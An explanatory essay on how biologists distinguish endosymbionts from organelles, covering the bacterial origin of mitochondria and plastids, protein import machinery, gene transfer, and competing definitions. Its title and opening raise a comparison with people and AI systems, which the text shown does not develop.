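# Where an endosymbiont ends and an organelle begins, and whether the same tests could show that people have become components of AI-run systems

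## What biologists call an endosymbiont and an organelle

An endosymbiont is an organism that lives inside the cells of another, its host. An organelle is a specialised part of a cell. Two of the best-known organelles, the mitochondrion and the plastid, descend from bacteria that became endosymbionts more than a billion years ago. Biologists agree on that history but disagree about what made these endosymbionts into organelles. The disagreement has grown more pressing because many bacteria now living inside insects, algae and amoebae share some features with organelles and lack others. A few biologists have also asked whether people and artificial intelligence could merge in a comparable way, and the tests biologists use for bacteria would be a natural place to start.

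### Cells and their parts

Every cell has an outer membrane and contains genes, which are stretches of DNA that mostly serve as instructions for making proteins. Proteins do most of the cell's chemical work. In bacteria and the superficially similar archaea, the DNA lies free in the cell. Animals, plants, fungi and protists (a varied group of mostly single-celled organisms) have eukaryotic cells, in which another membrane encloses the chromosomes, forming a compartment called the nucleus.

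Nearly all eukaryotic cells also contain mitochondria, which use oxygen to extract energy from food. Plastids occur in plants and algae. The green ones, chloroplasts, carry out photosynthesis. Others store starch in roots or give fruits their colour, and one kind can often turn into another (Renna, Papini and colleagues, *Plant plastids*, 2025). Mitochondria and plastids usually contain a small genome of their own and the machinery for making proteins from it.

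In 1884 the German zoologist Karl Möbius proposed a diminutive of "organ" for the working parts of single-celled organisms, and biologists later applied the term to many kinds of structures they could see in cells through a microscope. Gruber (2019), in *What's in a name?*, points out that the term at first had no connection with where a structure came from. In this sense, the nucleus is an organelle, and so is the flagellum, the whip-like structure many cells use to swim. Some biologists have since reserved the word for mitochondria and plastids, as does a popular German textbook of cell biology. The dispute over where an endosymbiont ends and an organelle begins concerns only organelles that descend from endosymbionts, and in that literature "organelle" on its own usually means one of these.

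"Endosymbiont" is also a loose term, since an endosymbiont need not benefit its host. *Endosymbiosis* (2022), a textbook chapter, notes that the relationship may benefit both partners, benefit one at the other's expense or make little difference, and that the same pair can shift among these outcomes as the environment changes. Many corals acquire their photosynthetic algae anew in each generation, while other endosymbionts pass from a host to its offspring, which biologists call vertical transmission. Some vertically transmitted endosymbionts have evolved alongside their hosts for hundreds of millions of years.

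### How the bacterial origin became accepted

In the 1880s the botanist Andreas Schimper noted that plastids resemble cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, and in the early twentieth century Konstantin Mereschkowsky argued that plastids began as endosymbionts. Most biologists ignored the idea. Lynn Sagan, later Lynn Margulis, revived it in 1967 with "On the Origin of Mitosing Cells", which more than a dozen journals had reportedly rejected. She proposed that mitochondria, plastids and the bases of flagella were all once free-living cells.

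The debate that followed ran into the 1980s, as Gray (2017) recounts in *Lynn Margulis and the endosymbiont hypothesis*. One camp held that the organelles had come from outside the cell, and the other that they had developed within it. Biologists settled the matter by comparing DNA sequences from mitochondria and plastids with those of living bacteria. Ribosomes, the structures on which cells build proteins, were especially useful because all cells have them and their RNA changes slowly enough to preserve evidence of very old relationships.

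The biologist Ford Doolittle told Gitschier, in the interview *The Philosophical Approach*, that he had no ambitions in evolutionary research until Linda Bonen arrived in Halifax, Canada, with a method she had helped the microbiologist Carl Woese develop. In this method, the experimenter feeds a culture radioactive phosphorus, extracts the RNA, cuts it with enzymes and spreads the fragments into a pattern of spots. The more fragments two organisms share, the more closely related they are likely to be. Early comparisons of this kind, along with evidence from some chloroplast genes, pointed to cyanobacteria as the ancestors of chloroplasts. Sato, in *Complex origins of chloroplast membranes with photosynthetic machineries*, complains that biologists then forgot their earlier doubts rather quickly and treated this account as needing no further checks.

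Mitochondria were a harder case because their genetic systems differ so much between species. One critic, Henry Mahler, argued in 1981 that these systems looked like neither bacterial nor nuclear ones. Biologists later found that mitochondrial genomes in a group of protists, the jakobids, strongly resemble shrunken bacterial genomes. Together with biochemical evidence, these genomes made a good case that mitochondria descended from the Alphaproteobacteria, a large group of bacteria. Genetic evidence supported two of Margulis's proposals, but the third failed because nobody has found a genome belonging to the flagellum, despite a search for one.

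### The route of an imported protein

The genomes that settled the question are remnants of larger ones. In humans and yeast, nuclear genes encode about 99% of mitochondrial proteins (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*). Renna and colleagues put the figure for chloroplasts above 95%. These organelles therefore depend on protein import, the movement of proteins encoded in the host's nucleus into an endosymbiont or organelle.

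Rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, is a convenient example. It makes up roughly 30% of the protein in a leaf, and researchers have long used one of its pieces to study protein import, as *Functional Organization of Sequence Motifs in Diverse Transit Peptides of Chloroplast Proteins* explains. The complete enzyme has eight large subunits and eight small ones. In a plant, the gene for the large subunit is in the plastid's genome, and the genes for the small subunit are in the nucleus.

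The cell first copies a small-subunit gene into messenger RNA, which leaves the nucleus. Ribosomes in the cytosol, the fluid surrounding the organelles, translate the RNA into a chain of amino acids. The front of this chain is a targeting signal, which directs the protein to a particular compartment and is called a transit peptide in organelles. Receptor proteins on the plastid's surface, Toc34 and Toc159, bind the signal and direct the chain to Toc75, a barrel-shaped protein that forms a channel through the outer membrane. These three proteins belong to the TOC complex, short for "translocon at the outer chloroplast membrane". A second complex, TIC, moves the chain through the inner membrane. Its composition is still in dispute. *Functional Interaction Between Toc75 POTRA1 Domain and Tic22‐III in the Intermembrane Space* describes two proposed sets of components that share only the protein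 Tic20. Once the chain is inside the plastid, an enzyme cuts off the transit peptide, and the protein folds and joins the large subunits made there.

Mitochondria have a similar route built from different parts. The unfolded chain crosses the outer membrane through the TOM complex and, if it is bound for the interior, then passes through the TIM23 complex. According to *Mitochondrial protein import stress in Parkinson's disease*, the voltage across the inner membrane draws in the positively charged signal, and a motor that runs on ATP, the cell's chemical fuel, pulls in the rest of the chain. An enzyme inside then removes the signal. Another complex, TIM22, inserts certain proteins into the inner membrane, and some of these have targeting signals in the middle of the chain instead of at the front.

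The bacterium did not come with a ready-made system for importing proteins. Bacteria have several systems for moving proteins outwards, but these do not simply run in reverse, according to Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024) in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*. The import complexes combine parts of bacterial ancestry with parts that seem to have originated in eukaryotic cells. Many biologists take protein import as the mark of an organelle partly because such a system is difficult to evolve.

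### What happened to the endosymbiont's genes

The bacterium that gave rise to mitochondria probably had more than a thousand genes. No known mitochondrial genome encodes more than 66 proteins, and no known plastid genome encodes more than about 240. Protein counts vary widely in both groups. Sloan, Warren and colleagues (2018), in *Cytonuclear integration and coevolution*, report that the mitochondrial genome of the alga *Chromera velia* encodes two proteins, while that of most animals encodes 13.

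Many of the missing genes disappeared entirely. A bacterium inside a cell needs fewer genes than a free-living one, and where the host and endosymbiont both have a gene for the same job, one copy can be lost without much harm.

Other genes moved to the host's nucleus, a process called endosymbiotic gene transfer. Sloan and colleagues break it into three steps. First, a piece of the organelle's DNA enters a nuclear chromosome. The copy must then acquire the control sequences that nuclear genes need and, if its product is to return to the organelle, usually a targeting signal. Finally, the organelle loses the original. The first step happens surprisingly often. The inserted piece can be large, and one chromosome of the cress *Arabidopsis* contains a 620,000-letter insertion of mitochondrial DNA. Most insertions do nothing and eventually vanish. A successful transfer can take tens of millions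 of years, with working copies in both places for much of that time.

A few genes stayed in the organelle, chiefly those for the core parts of the respiratory and photosynthetic machinery and for making proteins. Why they stayed has long been unsettled. One possible reason is that many mitochondria use a slightly altered genetic code, so some of their genes would produce the wrong protein in the nucleus. Gruber also mentions a possible advantage in making certain proteins where the cell uses them. Even the genes for a single enzyme, such as Rubisco, can end up in different places. *Rubisco Assembly in the Chloroplast* reports that the large-subunit gene has remained in the plastid in every lineage, while the small-subunit gene moved to the nucleus in plants and green algae but stayed in the plastid in other algae.

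Genes have moved overwhelmingly from organelles to the nucleus, while proteins have moved overwhelmingly in the other direction. Neither movement was necessarily useful. Doolittle had argued that because organelles exist in many copies and spill DNA when they break down, accidents alone will carry genes to the nucleus far more often than back. Sloan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for proteins. Once import channels existed, stray host proteins could leak through them. If one happened to do the same job as a protein the organelle made for itself, the organelle could lose its gene for that protein, and the cell would then depend on the import. They offer this as a baseline against which to measure other causes and doubt that it explains everything.

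The gene for an imported protein therefore need not have come from the original bacterium. Large fractions of the proteins in mitochondria and plastids come from genes that the nucleus already had. Others come from horizontal gene transfer, the acquisition of genes from an organism that is not a parent. In these cases, the sources are mostly bacteria other than the endosymbiont. Many genes that did come from the endosymbiont now encode proteins that work elsewhere in the cell, so counting transferred genes is a poor way to measure how far an organelle depends on its host.

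Sørensen and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing genetic from metabolic integration. In genetic integration, an endosymbiont has lost essential genes and relies instead on imported proteins encoded by the host. Metabolic integration is dependence through the exchange of nutrients and other small molecules. An endosymbiont that is only metabolically integrated should, in theory, survive outside the host if someone supplied the right mixture of these molecules.

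### What hangs on the word

Whether biologists call something an endosymbiont or an organelle affects how many species they count. Human mitochondria have no separate species name because they are part of *Homo sapiens*. The citrus mealybug, by contrast, contains the bacterium *Tremblaya princeps*, which itself contains a second bacterium, *Moranella endobia*, and biologists count three species. *Tremblaya* has about 120 protein-coding genes, fewer than the plastids of red algae, so genome size cannot explain why it has a separate name. The cell biologist Peter Sitte described the formation of an organelle as two species becoming one, and Gruber concludes that the process leaves one fewer species.

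How many times evolution has produced organelles also depends on how the word is defined. Mitochondria are usually thought to have arisen once, and the plastids of plants and their algal relatives once, separately. Some other algae got their plastids later by taking in a whole alga. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* (Záhonová, Doležal and colleagues, 2026) tested a rival proposal that the much-reduced mitochondria of metamonads, a group of protists, came from a different bacterium. Of 87 protein families from these organelles, 14 traced to the Alphaproteobacteria, the bacteria usually linked to mitochondria, compared with 5 of 930 among the group's ancestral proteins generally. Oxymonads, metamonads that have lost the organelle, had none of these. The numbers are small, but the 14 include proteins for import and other basic mitochondrial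 functions, where signs of a shared ancestor would be expected, so a single origin of mitochondria looks fairly secure.

Záhonová and colleagues also count as organelles the chromatophore of the amoeba *Paulinella*, the nitrogen-fixing nitroplast of a marine alga and the spheroid bodies of certain diatoms, and they allow that there may be others. A strict definition could exclude some of these, and a loose one could add many of the bacteria that live in insects. Any claim that endosymbionts become organelles extremely rarely therefore depends on the definition used.

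These younger partnerships also offer the best chance of seeing how an endosymbiont becomes an organelle. The two ancient cases are so old that biologists must reconstruct them by comparing modern organelles with modern bacteria, which reveals little about the order of events or how import began. A partnership at an earlier stage might show whether simpler import routes exist and whether new organelles arrive at the same solutions as the old ones. Gruber finds the research exciting but is wary of phrases such as "organelles in the making". Biologists see *Paulinella* at only one point in its evolution, and its descendants will not necessarily come to resemble a plant's plastids.

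## The view that importing host-made proteins makes an organelle

Gruber describes as widely accepted the criterion that an endosymbiont has become an organelle once some of its genes have moved to the host's nucleus and it receives their protein products back. Biologists took this criterion from a short paper by Cavalier-Smith and Lee (1985), *Protozoa as Hosts for Endosymbioses and the Conversion of Symbionts into Organelles*. The paper pointed out that for every gene that moved to the nucleus, the cell had to evolve a way of getting the protein into or across the organelle's membranes. Cavalier-Smith and Lee thought endosymbionts rarely became organelles because the process was this complicated. The criterion was at issue in a dispute over *Paulinella*, to which Theissen and Martin (2006) contributed *The difference between organelles and endosymbionts*. A later commentary, *Evolving a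 photosynthetic organelle*, reports general agreement that a true organelle must at least have some mechanism for importing host proteins.

This view appeals partly because protein import can distinguish endosymbionts from organelles when genome size cannot. *Nasuia deltocephalinicola*, a bacterium that supplies amino acids to sap-feeding insects, has only 137 predicted protein-coding genes, which is within the range of organelles. Ball, Baurain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Obligate intracellular bacterial pathogens as major players in the metabolic integration* that such a number means something different in an endosymbiont than in an organelle. As far as anyone can tell, most endosymbionts contain only the proteins they encode themselves. But according to *Evidence Supporting an Antimicrobial Origin of Targeting Peptides to Endosymbiotic Organelles*, about 1,000 proteins work in mitochondria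 and more than 2,000 in chloroplasts, far more than their own genomes encode, so the genes for most of these proteins are outside the organelle.

### Why import is hard to evolve

Mitochondria and plastids both descend from bacteria with two membranes and, between them, a wall of peptidoglycan, a mesh of sugars and short chains of amino acids. In such bacteria, the Sec system pushes unfolded proteins through the inner membrane, the Tat system does the same for folded ones, and the BAM complex installs barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membrane. None of these can simply run in reverse to import proteins, so Sørensen and colleagues conclude that the envelope must have been extensively rebuilt. Mitochondria and most plastids lost the wall, though it survives in the plastids of mosses and one group of algae. Both organelles also lost the lipopolysaccharides that cover the outside of such bacteria.

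The channels in the import complexes also have mixed ancestry. Toc75, in the outer membrane of chloroplasts, belongs to the same protein family as the core of the bacterial BAM complex, but it forms its channel jointly with a relative of Toc159, a protein that probably originated in eukaryotes. Tom40, the mitochondrial counterpart of Toc75, is related to a pore for small molecules, and nobody has identified a bacterial precursor of Tom40 or that pore. Natural selection cannot favor a part because it will be useful later, so each part of the import route had to be useful, or at least harmless, when it first appeared.

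Targeting signals probably evolved more easily than import channels. *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import* describes an experiment that mixed proteins from *Monocercomonoides exilis*, a protist without mitochondria, with hydrogenosomes, which are relatives of mitochondria, from the parasite *Trichomonas vaginalis*. A small fraction of the proteins entered the hydrogenosomes, mostly inefficiently but reproducibly, so a few host proteins might have entered an early organelle by accident in the same way. But hydrogenosomes already have import channels, so the experiment suggests how a cell could come to have proteins that a channel can import and leaves open how the channel arose.

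### Where the machinery came from

Two accounts disagree about which partner's genome produced the innovations. Gross and Bhattacharya (2011), in *Endosymbiont or host*, favour the host's. Bacteria confined to a line of hosts live in small populations and cannot exchange genes with free-living relatives, so they accumulate harmful mutations and lose genes, a process known as Muller's ratchet. Gross and Bhattacharya argue that such a genome is unlikely to evolve complex new machinery. The host's genome could still gain genes, either by duplication or from other organisms. If the host relied on its endosymbiont, selection would also favour any host gene that made up for the decay.

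Gross and Bhattacharya propose that the process ran from the outside in. At first, host proteins could reach only the outer membrane. Its pores regulate which small molecules get through, so control over them would have been useful straight away. Host proteins then gained access to the space between the membranes, the inner membrane and finally the interior. As support, they note that no mitochondrial genome sequenced at the time encoded any of the import machinery, which would be odd if the machinery had evolved there.

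In the rival account, which Gross and Bhattacharya attribute to Alcock and colleagues among others, the bacterium's existing proteins were adapted for import before their genes moved. The best-known evidence for this was a claimed evolutionary relationship between the inner-membrane channels of mitochondria and LivH, a family of bacterial amino acid transporters. Gross and Bhattacharya traced the claim to a partial alignment of 52 amino acids from five proteins, and their own search found no clear similarity. Martijn Huynen, who refereed their paper, tried a more sensitive method and found none either.

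Antimicrobial peptides provide a better case for the endosymbiont. These are short chains of amino acids that many organisms use to kill bacteria, often by damaging their membranes. Some bacteria defend themselves by taking the peptides in and digesting them. Caspari and Lafontaine (2021), in *The role of antimicrobial peptides in the evolution of endosymbiotic protein import*, suggest that the ancestors of organelles did this when their hosts attacked them. If a chance rearrangement then joined the gene for such a peptide to the gene for another protein, the bacterium would have taken in both, destroyed the peptide and kept the protein, so that the peptide in effect served as a targeting signal.

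The chemistry is consistent with targeting signals having evolved from antimicrobial peptides. The signals and one class of these peptides both form positively charged helices with a water-repelling side. Synthetic targeting signals can kill bacteria, and antimicrobial peptides attached to a fluorescent protein have carried it into the mitochondria or chloroplast of a living alga. The enzymes that cut up the signals also have bacterial relatives. The resemblance could still be a coincidence of function, because existing import channels accept roughly 3% to 5% of sequences picked at random from genomes, provided they fold into the right sort of helix. Caspari and Lafontaine reply that coincidence would not explain the channels or the enzymes.

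Gáspár Jékely, another referee of Gross and Bhattacharya's paper, complained that the debate conflates three separate questions: what the parts descend from, which membrane changed first and which genome the mutations occurred in. A channel protein, for example, may descend from the bacterium but have acquired its new function only after its gene reached the nucleus, which is how Gross and Bhattacharya explain Toc75. They also conceded in reply that some early changes could have happened inside the endosymbiont. Present-day sequences may not settle where the changes happened, since genes that moved more than a billion years ago would now be in the nucleus on either account. The answer does affect how hard it was for protein import to evolve, because a bacterium that already took in peptides to protect itself would have had a good part of the route in place.

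### From import to dependence

The 1985 criterion became harder to defend when researchers found host proteins inside bacteria that nobody wanted to call organelles. Rhizobia, the soil bacteria that fix nitrogen in the root nodules of legumes, are one example. The legume *Medicago truncatula* has about 700 genes for short peptides that it makes almost exclusively in its nodules and delivers to the bacteria. These peptides make the bacteria grow longer, accumulate extra copies of their genome and lose the ability to reproduce. But every seedling has to acquire its own rhizobia from the soil, and no plant gene has taken over a function that the bacteria lost. Sørensen and colleagues class the peptides as effectors, proteins that manipulate the bacterium without replacing any lost function, and do not count rhizobia as organelles.

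Eva Nowack, one of Sørensen's co-authors, had proposed a more exact definition a decade earlier. An endosymbiont becomes an organelle when gene loss has left it unable to survive and multiply without proteins encoded by the host's nuclear genes. The host must also pass it on to its offspring and benefit from it. It does not matter where those genes originally came from. This definition rightly drops half of Cavalier-Smith and Lee's criterion, because a bacterium that relies on an imported protein is just as reliant if the gene was always the host's.

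Nowack also questioned the usual order of events. On the older account, genes moved to the nucleus first, and import evolved to bring their products back. Nowack suggested that import could come early, as a means for the host to control the endosymbiont's growth and behaviour. Sørensen and colleagues have since worked this into a sequence:

1. The host directs a few effectors at the endosymbiont, and these stabilise the partnership.
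2. A host protein that can do the same job as one of the endosymbiont's own proteins begins to get inside.
3. Mutations can now disable the endosymbiont's gene without killing it. If no nutrient could make up for the loss, the endosymbiont has become dependent on the import.
4. A general import route with its own targeting signal evolves, and hundreds of other proteins come to use it.

Work such as copying DNA is a likely candidate for the third step, because it has to happen inside the endosymbiont and small molecules can't replace the enzyme that does it.

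Some evidence suggests that protein import began early. Rhizobia receive host-made proteins, and certain weevils send an antimicrobial peptide into a bacterium that their ancestors acquired only about 20 million years ago and that still has a large genome. These cases show that import can begin before gene transfer or heavy gene loss, but not that it came first in mitochondria. Rhizobia also show that a host can tightly control bacteria for tens of millions of years without turning them into organelles.

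### Proteins and nutrients

Given the distinction between genetic and metabolic integration, an experimenter could in principle test Nowack's line by trying to grow the endosymbiont outside its host. A metabolically integrated endosymbiont should grow if given the right nutrients, even if the host had also been sending it effectors, while a genetically integrated one should die no matter how rich the medium is.

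*Fukatsuia symbiotica*, a bacterium that lives inside pea aphid cells and passes from mother to offspring, can also grow outside its host. *Experimental uncoupling of hosts and endosymbionts* (Feng and Wilson, 2024) describes how Maeda and colleagues cultured it on its own in a simple medium of known composition. When they put it back into aphids, it colonised them and passed to later generations. A bacterium can therefore live inside cells and be inherited without being genetically dependent on its host.

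When nobody has managed to culture an endosymbiont, its genome gives a rougher indication of how much it depends on its host. Elhai (2026), in *Genomes of N2-fixing endosymbionts of unicellular eukaryotes and host-independence*, examined six nitrogen-fixing endosymbionts of diatoms, which are algae with glassy shells. All six have kept the genes for copying DNA, transcribing it and building ribosomes, and for all but three of 27 DNA repair proteins. Some seem to need little from the host except a source of carbon. The nitroplast, by contrast, lacks an enzyme that nearly all bacteria use to start making proteins, and the *Paulinella* chromatophore lacks one that joins pieces of DNA. Both get the missing enzyme from the host. Elhai notes that the diatom endosymbionts may need host proteins that the analysis did not consider.

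Failure to grow in a flask is much weaker evidence than success. Researchers tried to culture *Spiroplasma poulsonii*, which lives in fruit flies, in the 1980s, but other laboratories could not repeat the only reported success. *In Vitro Culture of the Insect Endosymbiont Spiroplasma poulsonii Highlights Bacterial Genes* reports that a reliable method came only after biologists had learned more about the bacterium's needs, including the host lipids from which it builds its membrane, and that the missing ingredient was a nutrient. Feng and Wilson note that endosymbionts with larger genomes are more likely to grow in culture, but that does not help much either, because a bacterium with few genes may be short of nutrients, proteins or both.

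### The criterion as a series of questions

Nowack's version can be put as six yes-or-no questions about something that lives inside a cell.

1. Does it descend from an organism that once lived independently? If not, it may be an organelle in the broad sense, like the nucleus, but this dispute does not concern it.
2. Does the host pass it on to its offspring? If not, it is an endosymbiont. Rhizobia drop out here.
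3. Does the host benefit from it? If not, it is a parasite or a passenger.
4. Do proteins encoded in the host's nucleus get inside it? If not, it is at most metabolically integrated.
5. Do any of those proteins do work for which it has lost the genes? If not, they are effectors or extras.
6. Would it fail to survive and multiply without them, even with every nutrient supplied? If so, it is an organelle. If not, it remains an endosymbiont.

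Mitochondria and plastids pass all six tests. Cavalier-Smith and Lee's version also requires that some of the imported proteins come from genes the endosymbiont once had. Neither version sets a minimum age, a maximum genome size or a quota of imported proteins.

For most endosymbionts, the fourth question is the first we can't answer, because nobody has looked. Sørensen and colleagues doubt that the most reduced insect endosymbionts can survive on nutrients alone, because some have lost essential genes for handling DNA or building membranes. If they are right, insects contain many unrecognised organelles. Missing genes do not always imply import, though. Many insect endosymbionts have few transporters to move small molecules in and out, and Ball and colleagues suggest that antimicrobial peptides may make their membranes leaky. That could explain the missing transporters, but a leak of small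 molecules would not replace a missing enzyme for copying DNA.

### Whether the criterion singles out one mechanism

Becoming an organelle involves more than importing proteins. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei* lists six processes in the history of mitochondria and plastids: gene loss, import channels, linked metabolism, nuclear control of division, contact sites between membranes, and signalling in both directions. This raises the question of why one of the six should decide whether something is an organelle. Oborník (2019), in *In the beginning was the word*, asks whether a single transferred gene with an imported product would be enough. Oborník observes that patients who cannot make a protein and have to receive it from outside do not stop being human.

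The comparison is a good objection to the bare import criterion but a weaker one to Nowack's. A patient can get the protein from any supplier, and the defect belongs to one person or family. In an organelle, the whole lineage has lost the gene, and the replacement protein is encoded in the nucleus of the surrounding cell. Dependence on the host's genes is what matters, and import is how that dependence arises in the cases biologists know. Sørensen and colleagues mention another possibility, that the host's messenger RNA enters the endosymbiont and is translated there. They think this very unlikely, partly because evolution has conserved the amino acid sequences of targeting signals, and there would be no reason to conserve them if the proteins were never imported. But if it did happen, the endosymbiont would rely just as heavily on nuclear genes, and it would be perverse to deny that it was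 an organelle because RNA had crossed the membrane instead of protein.

Oborník's question about numbers is harder to dismiss. Nowack's criterion, taken literally, requires only one indispensable protein. Elhai accepts that even one would matter if it really crossed the endosymbiont's membranes, since that would mean an import mechanism existed. Still, an endosymbiont that needs one host protein is in most other respects more like one that needs none than like a chloroplast.

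The criterion also needs a reason to count proteins for more than nutrients, since a bacterium that cannot make an essential amino acid will die without its host just as surely as one that cannot copy its DNA. A defender can answer that an amino acid is the same whichever cell makes it, so another host could supply it. This difference matters a great deal for Elhai's question, which was whether a nitrogen-fixing endosymbiont could be moved into crop plants. Elhai finds it barely credible that a land plant could supply the hundreds of proteins the nitroplast imports. The diatom endosymbionts look more promising, but they too are adapted to a particular kind of host, and crop plants probably do not supply the carbon sources they seem to use. Giving the endosymbionts a glucose transporter might solve that problem, and it would be a far smaller job than rebuilding the nitroplast's protein supply.

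## The view that integration comes in degrees, with no fixed line

An endosymbiont that needs one protein from its host and a chloroplast that needs two thousand both count as organelles under Nowack's definition. Some biologists would rather measure how far two partners have merged than look for the point at which one becomes part of the other. After other researchers sequenced the genome of the *Paulinella* chromatophore, Keeling and Archibald (2008) took up the question in *Organelle evolution*. They thought the chromatophore showed how the boundary between "endosymbiont" and "organelle" can blur.

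### Three measures of integration

Keeling and Archibald's scheme, as Gruber describes it, covers genetic, cellular and metabolic integration. Genetic integration is measured by how many genes the endosymbiont has lost and how many host-encoded proteins travel to it. Sørensen and colleagues use the phrase more strictly. Cellular integration is high if the endosymbiont divides in step with its host and reliably reaches both daughter cells and later generations. Metabolic integration is the extent to which each partner's chemistry fills gaps in the other's.

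Keeling and Archibald considered all three criteria soft, and predicted that a line between organelles and endosymbionts would "never be completely unambiguous". Endosymbionts can lose genes one at a time, and no particular number of imported proteins is a natural place to draw the line. Partners can coordinate their division loosely or tightly, and exchange one nutrient or dozens.

An endosymbiont can also score highly on one measure and poorly on another. Oborník (2022), in *Organellar Evolution*, discusses the dinotoms, single-celled algae that each contain an almost complete second alga, a diatom with its own nucleus, mitochondria and plastids. The diatom supplies its host with the products of photosynthesis, much as a plastid would, and divides in step with the host. But host-made proteins probably never enter the diatom. Only one membrane separates the two, and Oborník suspects the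 usual import routes cannot work across it. The table compares the dinotoms with mitochondria and with the algae that live in corals, using Gruber's and Oborník's assessments.

| Partnership | Genetic integration | Cellular integration | Metabolic integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria and their cells | Very high: nuclear genes encode most of the proteins | High: daughter cells receive them at every division | Very high |
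| Algae in corals | Low: no transferred genes or imported proteins found | Intermediate: some corals pass them on, many acquire them anew | High |
| Diatoms in dinotoms | Probably none | High: host and diatom divide in step | Probably lower than in other plastids |

The diatoms are more integrated than the coral algae on the cellular measure and probably less integrated on the metabolic one. Which of them is closer to being an organelle depends on how much weight each measure gets, and the measures don't determine those weights.

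A test based only on genetic integration could class some viruses as organelles. Some viruses insert their DNA into a host's chromosomes, and the host copies it and passes it on to its offspring. Oborník writes that viruses are probably the most closely genetically integrated entities known, but that nobody would call them organelles.

### What a good line would have to rest on

McCutcheon and Keeling returned to the subject in 2014, after other researchers had found an aphid protein inside one of the aphid's endosymbiotic bacteria. They asked whether there was a line between endosymbionts and organelles at all. If there was, they wrote, biologists should draw it by "evolutionary and mechanistic distinctions" and not by tradition or historical accident. Gruber, who does want a line, fully agrees with this condition, but it leaves open whether any line meets it.

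The "symbionelle" shows how demanding the condition is. Reyes-Prieto and colleagues, whose proposal Gruber summarises, coined the word for insect endosymbionts with genomes smaller than that of a theoretical minimal cell, the simplest cell that could live on its own in a very rich medium. With so few genes, a symbionelle must get help from its host or another endosymbiont. Reyes-Prieto and colleagues still distinguished symbionelles from mitochondria and plastids, which have two membranes, rely on protein import, divide in step with the host cell and evolved in single-celled organisms.

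The lower boundary of this category does have a mechanism behind it. It is very close to Nowack's test, except that the answer is inferred from genome size. The two differ when the help comes from a second bacterium, because Nowack requires proteins encoded in the host's nucleus. The boundary is also only as reliable as the estimate of the minimum genome size, which depends on assumptions about what the medium can provide.

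The upper boundary is weaker because having evolved in a single-celled organism is a fact about where something happened, not a mechanism like protein import or coordinated division. If an insect endosymbiont came to work exactly like a mitochondrion, its origin in a many-celled animal would be a poor reason to give it a different name. A third category therefore leaves biologists with two boundaries to defend instead of one.

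In *Symbiosis becoming permanent* (2015), Keeling, McCutcheon and Doolittle asked whether the search for a definition makes the process look simpler than it is. A definition picks out one change, but an organelle's history contains many, and they need not happen in the same order each time. Sometimes there may not be a single endosymbiont whose history biologists could follow. Oborník points out that algae that replace one plastid with another can reuse machinery left over from the first. He suggests that mitochondria might likewise be the last in a series of endosymbionts, which would help explain why only a minority of their proteins trace back to their supposed bacterial ancestor. If so, some of the host's adaptations for integration were in place before the future mitochondrion arrived. This remains speculative for mitochondria, since horizontal gene transfer and the host's own genes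 could also explain the mixed origins of their proteins.

### Calling mitochondria bacteria

In 2019, Oborník drew the more radical conclusion that there is no well-defined border between endosymbiotic bacteria and organelles. Some of these bacteria use proteins that their own DNA does not encode, cannot live without their hosts, and are essential to those hosts. Biologists have treated all three traits as characteristics of organelles. Oborník proposed calling mitochondria and plastids bacteria and giving them bacterial names. The mitochondrion of the alga *Vitrella brassicaformis*, for example, would become *Mitovitrella brassicaformis*. The microbiologist Mark Pallen had made a similar suggestion in 2011.

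The practical case for the change is that names influence how people study things. Specialists in protists studied microsporidia, a group of parasites that live inside cells, for more than a century before the parasites turned out to be related to fungi. The two fields describe cell structures in incompatible terms, and Oborník complains that nobody can now tell which parts of a microsporidian correspond to which parts of a fungus. Something similar may have happened with organelles, because many people who work on mitochondria never think of using a bacteriologist's methods. People in medicine have sometimes been quicker to see the connection. The malaria parasite is a eukaryote, but antibiotics such as rifampin can work against it because it has organelles of bacterial origin.

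The proposal would also count mitochondria among the bacteria in the human body. At a conservative estimate of 100 per cell, a body contains about 3,000 trillion mitochondria, roughly 80 times the usual estimate for the bacteria of the human microbiome. All the photosynthesis now credited to plants and algae would be credited to bacteria instead.

Oborník compares mitochondria with patients who depend on an outside supply of a protein, here to make a different point from the one against the import criterion. Receiving a protein from elsewhere does not change what kind of organism a patient is, so it should not change what kind of organism a mitochondrion is either. That seems right, but a mitochondrion could still be an organelle. A pig kidney transplanted into a person would be pig tissue by descent and the patient's kidney by function. In the same way, a mitochondrion could be a bacterium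 by descent and a part of the cell by function. Biologists who call it an organelle are usually describing its function, while those who want to call it a bacterium are describing its ancestry.

Oborník admits to having a strict border. An endosymbiont becomes a true organelle when it loses the last of its bacterial genome, and with it the last trace of independence. This border puts some similar structures in different categories. *Helicosporidium* and *Polytomella* are green algae that have lost photosynthesis but kept a plastid. The plastid of *Helicosporidium* still has 26 protein-coding genes and would be a bacterium, while that of *Polytomella* has none and would be an organelle. The parasite *Amoebophrya ceratii* has mitochondria that still use oxygen but apparently contain no genome, so they would be organelles, while human mitochondria, with 13 protein-coding genes, would not. Defenders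 of the import criterion could answer Oborník's question about a single transferred gene by asking whether one remaining gene is enough to make a bacterium.

### Whether intermediate cases abolish the distinction

A tadpole turns into a frog gradually, but biologists still distinguish tadpoles from frogs. Likewise, there are clear cases of endosymbionts and organelles even though some endosymbionts are hard to classify. For example, the algae in a coral are endosymbionts, and the mitochondria in its cells are organelles.

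The lack of a sharp border also doesn't show which word to drop. If insect endosymbionts differ from mitochondria only by degree, biologists could just as well call both organelles as call both bacteria. Oborník expects them to find either change unacceptable. The reason to prefer "bacterium" is a separate principle, that classification should follow descent. But an argument from descent doesn't need the intermediate cases, since mitochondria would descend from bacteria even if no intermediates existed. The principle doesn't support Oborník's own border either, because losing a genome does not change an organelle's ancestry.

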